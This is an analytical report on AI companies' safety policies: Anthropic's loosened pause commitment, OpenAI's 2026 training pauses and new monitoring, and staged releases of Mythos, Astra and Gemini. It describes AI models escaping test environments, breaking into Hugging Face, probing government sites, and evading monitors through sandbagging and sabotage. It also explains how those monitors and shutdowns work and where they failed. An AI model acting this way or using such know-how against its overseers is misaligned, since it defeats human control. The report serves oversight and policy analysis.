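Suppose instead that A is well ahead, so that most of the danger comes from its own model. Once that model adds more than 6 points of risk, A should pause even if B never does. Anthropic accepts this in principle in Appendix A, but it is also the one that judges whether its lead is clear enough.

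A's pause might also cause B to stop by persuading a government to act. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of this exceeds 5 in 12, or about 42%. Karnofsky's grey zone is a reason to think the chance is far lower. Better evidence of danger would raise that chance, so the case for a lone pause could become much stronger after a serious accident.

If B feared the risk as much as A does, both would prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, and each would keep training only out of fear that the other would. A should then pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause too is above 5/9, or about 56%. Inspections could give A that confidence. Karnofsky does not think this describes today's industry, because he believes at least some companies would race regardless.

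The example also counts A's revenue as a benefit, though the public has no reason to count it. If half of the 6 points is revenue that benefits only A, the public is better off with a pause once A's model adds more than 3 points of risk, but A would still lose by pausing until the added risk reached 6. A binding promise is most useful between 3 and 6 points, where A would be tempted to continue against the public's interest.

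### What outsiders had relied on

Most of the critics did not ask Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it unworkable and agreed with dropping it, though he thinks Anthropic should stop scaling for other reasons. He complained that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a critic who found the conditions for pausing unclear, insisting that they were "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed they would not change.

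Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such assurances when making decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, to deflect critics, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than was sensible, that this deserved criticism, and that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the effect on regulation, saying that the company had hoped legislators would copy its rules.

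Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the commitment. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise the promise. If revision carries no penalty, a regulator or rival learns nothing from the promise about what the company will do. Max Tegmark summarized Anthropic's new position as "Nvm" ("never mind"). He is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding limits on AI.

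I think the critics are right about the central promise but overstate the case when they extend it to everything in the policy.

 

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, which include the ASL-3 protections. But it weakened its commitment to stronger ones later, including Security Level 4 and a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic also used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will tighten them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

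Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer that it say so honestly than make a promise it would break or use its exception to avoid. They value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting. They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more with little added burden, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

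In the spring, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Version 3.4 left Anthropic free to start this pause and to end it whenever it chooses.

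### Competition, investors and government

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for the change in its policy, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky puts more weight on the design flaws, and says that he and the company's leadership have somewhat different accounts of what changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the new version in October as necessary flexibility. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but argued that the industry needed to slow down.

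The evidence that investors influenced the change is circumstantial. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht. They expected companies to discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors in billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns. Karnofsky confirms that Anthropic considered the commercial damage a pause would do. But no public document shows that an investor asked for the change, and Thomas declined to discuss fundraising when Ó hÉigeartaigh raised it.

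Government influenced the decision mostly by doing little. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had expected a better environment for policy and co-ordination than it got. Karnofsky regrets how little interest there is in regulation strong enough to keep risks low. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's law, so the law did not hold the company to the promises in its voluntary policy.

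Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of War around the time it released version 3.0, so some people linked the change to direct pressure from Washington. The drafting history makes it unlikely that the dispute was the main cause. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and Thomas says that many staff could read something close to the final draft at least three months before its release. The board approved version 3.0 only shortly before the release, so the dispute could have affected the timing, but there is no evidence that it did.

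## OpenAI pauses training in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its most advanced training twice in the late summer of 2026. It paused first for two weeks, after its own models broke into another company, and then for eleven days, after a model escaped from a restricted training environment. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, but a rule at OpenAI still required the company to stop work on a sufficiently dangerous model until the right safeguards were in place.

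### From the July break-in to the October restart

In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp how serious the problem was.

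A second problem came from Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported this. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

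On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and announced plans to release the model with limits on its strongest cyber abilities.

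The second pause began on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model had found a gap in the network restrictions around its training environment and used it to query an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It told the public on 25 September, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

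### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, the lower of the framework's two ratings, High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
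- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in one piece of software. Astra did much better than Sol on that version too, and found two previously unreported flaws during the test. In the expert assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

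OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for both High and Critical models, but only Critical models also need them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The main danger from a High model is misuse by outside users, who cannot access it until release. A Critical model could do severe damage by itself during training or testing, and it would also be more valuable to a thief.

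Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that such a model needs, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). This condition is weaker than it appears because OpenAI had not settled those standards in advance. It could write them during the pause, decide that it had met them and resume development. It must also reduce the risks sufficiently, but the company itself judges what is sufficient.

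Three bodies share that judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. No outsider has a vote. The framework is voluntary, although European law requires frontier developers to have such a policy.

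### What stopped and what continued

The word "pause" covered several restrictions with different scopes and end dates.

| Period | What stopped | What continued | What OpenAI required before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Other research; soon also code execution by a more limited route | A separate check of each job |
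| Two weeks, over by 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research that met the new controls | Hardened research environments that had withstood simulated attacks, and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra training and tests that met them | A move to secured environments |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
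| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Work with less capable models | Tested fixes and further simulated attacks |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out the main security requirements. Any job that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation from other systems, and no single failure could give a model access to the internet. Safety and alignment research, which the pauses had also interrupted, moved to the new environments first. Mia Glaese, who leads that research at OpenAI, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

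OpenAI's August announcements covered reinforcement learning, evaluations and the running of models. They did not mention a halt to pretraining, the largest stage of training, and they put no limit on new chips or data centres. The company could therefore keep adding compute without slowing down while some of its research was paused.

Before the August restart, OpenAI wanted evidence that its newer models would behave better than those involved in the break-in. It gave models the hardest tasks from the cyber test that the July models had been working on, with a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This was a large improvement on the failure OpenAI already knew about, but less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, a different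 internal model escaped by another route. The test was therefore weak evidence of the safety of OpenAI's research as a whole.

After the second escape, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers of its network. It also abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment training.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier training runs before July, but not the evaluations in which the break-in happened. It later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This finding was OpenAI's main reason for extending monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. For Astra, OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools.

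In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These use much more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions over the whole task. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern emerging. If the alert is among the most serious, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

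OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, and that the figure varies a great deal between jobs. Headlines such as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* leave out what the percentage is a share of. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for inference and monitors half of it. Monitoring then takes 10 more units, which is 10% of all inference compute. If the company is limited to 100 units in total, it has to cut its useful inference to about 91 units to make room. Monitoring everything would take 20 more units or, under the same limit, cut useful inference to about 83.

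The share of model use that OpenAI monitors has risen since August, and by November it included nearly all use of frontier models inside and outside the company, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new safety measures. The 20% estimate came from training and evaluation work, and monitoring customers may be cheaper. But monitoring costs continue and grow as the company runs its models more, whereas the cost of a two-week pause ends when training resumes. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the monitoring cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It therefore has to come out of OpenAI's margins or its capacity for other work.

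### What changed for later training

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The company was still writing the rules that would put them into practice.

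A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and that the company will stop it within a minute if it does. The evidence for the first claim could be many failed escape attempts by the company's own strongest models. The second claim would need to be tested with regular drills. It would have been false at OpenAI on 20 September, and a drill would probably have exposed the broken shutdown. The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on who reviews it. OpenAI has said that it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient, but so far OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

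In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, and it now trains frontier models without internet access. Staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. For release, OpenAI adds outside testing of the most capable models and has investigators look for misuse across many accounts.

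The review before staff use fills a gap in the earlier framework, which focused on release and required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. A model below that level can still damage the company's own systems once hundreds of employees use it in their daily work.

OpenAI also built a central system, the Control Room, that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay occurs because the system stores each permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The Control Room cuts off the model itself, so it works even if the researcher's program has no way to stop it. The models also stop if the Control Room fails.

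The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act, which was up to 18 minutes in September. If the person who acknowledged the alert had given the order at once, the Control Room would have stopped the run in less than 20 minutes, instead of nearly three hours. OpenAI has also made the shutdown automatic when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, though an automatic shutdown failed in September.

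OpenAI has good reason to want faster controls, because its research now involves far more activity than people can monitor. In one project, it set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. With more compute, it can run more agents at once, and each can do more before anyone checks its work.

### Whether the framework caused the pauses

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also cited Astra's test results and a framework that required it to slow down. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

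The dates suggest that the break-in was the stronger reason for the pause. OpenAI restricted its research clusters immediately afterwards, weeks before it had any finding about Astra. In September it said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and gave it time to harden its training systems. It gave no start date, but Condon says the pause began in July. If so, it began before the framework could have required it. The new monitoring rules also covered models at Sol's level, which OpenAI had rated only High, so the framework did not require those safeguards during development.

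The framework did affect how OpenAI handled Astra. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical the day after reaching that conclusion, and at the same time paused the Astra work that failed to meet the new requirements. Without a written threshold, OpenAI could much more easily have treated strong test results as good news and continued the work. OpenAI also had to explain its decision publicly because it had defined the Critical level years earlier.

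The framework played no part in the second pause, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI stopped training because a model had escaped, and did not cite any new threshold. This suggests a weakness in the framework's design. It sorts models by what they can do, but both emergencies arose from what models did in environments that failed to contain them. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond the framework, and began rewriting it.

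Some experts thought the framework should have stopped OpenAI sooner. They told Fortune in July that the models behind the break-in might already have crossed the Critical line, because they had attacked another company's systems with no human directing them. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, but a research model that it never intended to release had done most of the damage. The second of the two conditions for a Critical rating describes something close to what happened. It is debatable whether Hugging Face counted as a well-protected target, and the models had been told to find attacks, though not to attack Hugging Face. Even so, the July incident was at least as strong a reason to consider a Critical rating as the test results that led to one in August.

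### Who could check

Outsiders learned a great deal about the incidents. CrowdStrike, a security company, advised on OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the models' misaligned behaviour and published their own report. Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems and made its disclosure before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The US Senate also opened an investigation.

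The pauses themselves were much harder to verify, because a stopped training run doesn't leave traces on other people's computers as an escaped model does. Without needing OpenAI's confirmation, the AI evaluator Transluce reported in September that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. But Transluce could not have seen from outside whether OpenAI was training a model that day. The dates and scope of both pauses come from OpenAI.

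OpenAI made some effort to tell outsiders more. It published its first reports under a new disclosure policy three days before the second escape (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

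The same article reported that METR and Redwood had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. They announced this on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed. If those vulnerabilities already existed on 1 October, OpenAI restarted with defences that outsiders could still bypass. The company would have learned more by inviting them to test the new defences before the restart and publishing the result.

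The embedded assessors who arrived in November are better placed to check a future pause. The terms OpenAI announced include a secure environment on its premises, discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes. An assessor with access to training-job records could confirm in an afternoon that a run had stopped. OpenAI has not promised to let assessors decide when training may resume.

### The cost in time, and whether the pauses were long enough

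OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. The largest training run lost at least ten days, from the August announcement to the restart, and as many as 39 if OpenAI had kept it on hold since tracing the break-in on 20 July. The second pause could have added another 11 days. Twenty-five days is about an eighth of the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight models in cyber capabilities, and a larger part of any lead OpenAI had over its direct rivals.

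Those rivals did not pause. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The claim was not very persuasive, since Anthropic's models had also broken out of test environments that summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's models, mostly Mythos 5.

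OpenAI's pauses showed that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable training for a few weeks and remain at the frontier. They do not settle whether Karnofsky was right that a company pausing alone gives its rivals an advantage, because they were short and OpenAI had its own urgent reason to fix systems that its models could break out of.

Critics doubted that a few weeks were enough. Axios suggested that a temporary pause might not solve the problem, and Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, said researchers at the labs had found the problem more widespread than they first thought. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether OpenAI had acted too late, after repeated escapes, and whether its framework would hold under commercial pressure. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment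 Forum, a site for AI safety research, called on companies to publish the criteria for adequate safeguards before they decide whether a model needs them. Otherwise, it argued, they will improvise measures that last a few months and then fail against a stronger model.

The second escape, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, supports the critics' case, though a longer August pause would not necessarily have prevented it. OpenAI had missed a gap in its network, and its automatic shutdown did not work. Another month would have helped only if the company had spent it testing the network and the shutdown, so published criteria would be more useful than a longer pause.

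There is also reason to suspect that the August announcement was partly publicity. OpenAI revealed the two-week pause after it had ended, at a press briefing on the same day that TIME published an interview with Sam Altman about putting safety before momentum. It presented the pause as evidence that it was "pacing" development, a word from a public letter that AI companies had joined in signing. But a company concerned mainly with publicity would probably not have kept its largest run on hold for another ten days, or published an account of a failed shutdown. In September, OpenAI stopped for five days before telling anyone.

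OpenAI also had little to gain from the US government. The day after the September announcement became news, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The government had not ordered either pause.

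## How companies decide what to release: Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company that has trained a dangerous model must decide who may use it and on what terms. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, three weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

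| Model | Launch | Who could use it | What the company held back | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Anyone | No part of the model | 22 days later |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | About 50 organisations | All general use | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anyone | Most help with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Same day |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Anyone | Advanced cybersecurity functions | Same day |

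### Mythos Preview goes to about 50 organisations

The public learned of Mythos on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported that a data leak had exposed a draft announcement of the model. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and "being deliberate about how we release it". Twelve days later the company said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available.

Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

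Anthropic based the restriction on what the model had done in testing. Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write working attacks. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important software before other developers had similar models, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous outputs.

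Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says in a footnote that the decision to restrict the model's release did not stem from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy did not require the restrictions because it has no threshold for cyberattacks and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risk was still low. Anthropic could therefore have reversed its most restrictive release decision without changing the policy.

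### One model in two forms

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it now considered strong enough. Either that statement was already out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company accepted weaker safeguards than it had said were necessary.

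Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn attributed the timing of the first public Mythos release to greater confidence in the safeguards, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The article also noted that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The listing gave Anthropic a commercial motive, though nothing published shows that this motive determined the date. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams.

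Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners and planned a separate programme for biologists.

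Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This margin means that someone who gets slightly past the boundary usually reaches only harmless material. The company said the classifiers triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some users much more than others. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 instead, so a working biologist might have got little use out of Fable.

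Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The company has kept the two forms through later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the same split for version 5.1 in September, and it continued with 5.2 in November. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes. The security programme also covers cheaper general models. Test results suggest this is necessary, because a restriction on one model soon becomes outdated when the next general model has the same abilities. On CyScenarioBench,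 a cybersecurity test, Claude Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, whereas the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

### Whether Anthropic lacked the compute

Some people suspected that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this accusation had grown louder by May, and that Anthropic said its motive was purely safety.

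The leaked drafts partly support the sceptics. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos*, they described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was trying to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic also lacked the server capacity to keep up with demand, which had made Claude less reliable. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, according to The Information.

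But a shortage of compute does not explain the form of the restriction. A company short of capacity can raise prices, cap usage or run a waiting list. It has no reason to choose customers by the software they maintain, or to forbid every use except cybersecurity. It would also be odd to give away up to $100 million of scarce capacity, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price. The leaked drafts included a plan to start with customers testing cybersecurity uses, and a warning that such models could outpace defenders.

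The June release is a better test of whether Anthropic restricted access because of misuse or limited capacity. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which was 60% less than for Mythos Preview. The two models presumably cost about the same to run, so limiting Mythos 5 to a few partners while selling Fable 5 to everyone saved little compute for each request, and the restriction must have been mainly about misuse. Anthropic dealt with capacity separately and openly. Subscribers were to have Fable 5 for two weeks at no extra cost, then pay by usage until there was enough capacity to include it in subscriptions again.

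Most likely, fear of misuse determined who got Mythos Preview, and the cost of running it affected how long everyone else waited. Anthropic's claim that safety was the only reason is hard to reconcile with a draft that tied general release to efficiency.

### What the US government asked for

The US government influenced access to these models without a settled procedure. In mid-April, White House officials met Dario Amodei while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Two weeks later, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, The Star reported in *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

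The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the government objected over security and compute. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint". Anthropic expanded access on 2 June, after what it said was close work with the government. This expansion was about twice the size of the one the White House had opposed.

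On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

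The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if it became the general standard.

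A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the technique added little danger, but it does not address the official's complaint about how the company behaved.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless coding more often. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would report significant jailbreaks, assign staff to help government testers, and provide compute for government testing and research.

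Other companies faced similar requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers in late June because the government had asked it to, and described the regulatory environment as ad hoc. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block releases but objects to the current procedure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing above a compute threshold, and government authority to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. The proposal includes protections against political favouritism.

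### General access to Astra, with limits

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, just under four weeks after saying that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It gave ordinary users the model with strong safeguards and gave a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to extend those functions to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

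Astra has layered safeguards. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check for misuse that gets past the training. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk. It also extended its internal monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions to cover customers' use, and the monitors can stop a task that seems unauthorised.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with jailbreak prompts about cybersecurity, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the test may exaggerate it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed set of prompts came from attacking models that had been told to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts the earlier models at a disadvantage. To check that Astra had not simply learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker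 it had not used to generate training data.

An 8.5% failure rate would also be poor protection by itself, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a series of them may get an account flagged. The classifiers and account checks have to stop most persistent attackers.

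The system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The lower count is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of good behaviour because Astra is better at avoiding flags.

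OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or its coding product Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. The announcement gave no rate for these mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI also acknowledged the limits would prevent some work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. Fable's approach is less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from a weaker model.

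### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about disclosure, and it took place when models were much less capable. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 and called the release experimental. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Google published a short report on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April.

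In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit, TIME reported. Companies at the summit had promised to be open about how they assess risks and how governments and other outsiders are involved. The parliamentarians' letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it and to set firm dates for its safety reports.

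Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it also told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. Tests done then can improve later safeguards but cannot inform the decision to release. The critics had a good case that Google had gone against the purpose of the Seoul commitments, but a weaker case that it had broken their wording, which set no deadline for a report.

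Google has since published its safety documentation more promptly. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the tests under its safety framework. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so a three-week delay could now bring a legal penalty.

### What staged access gains and costs

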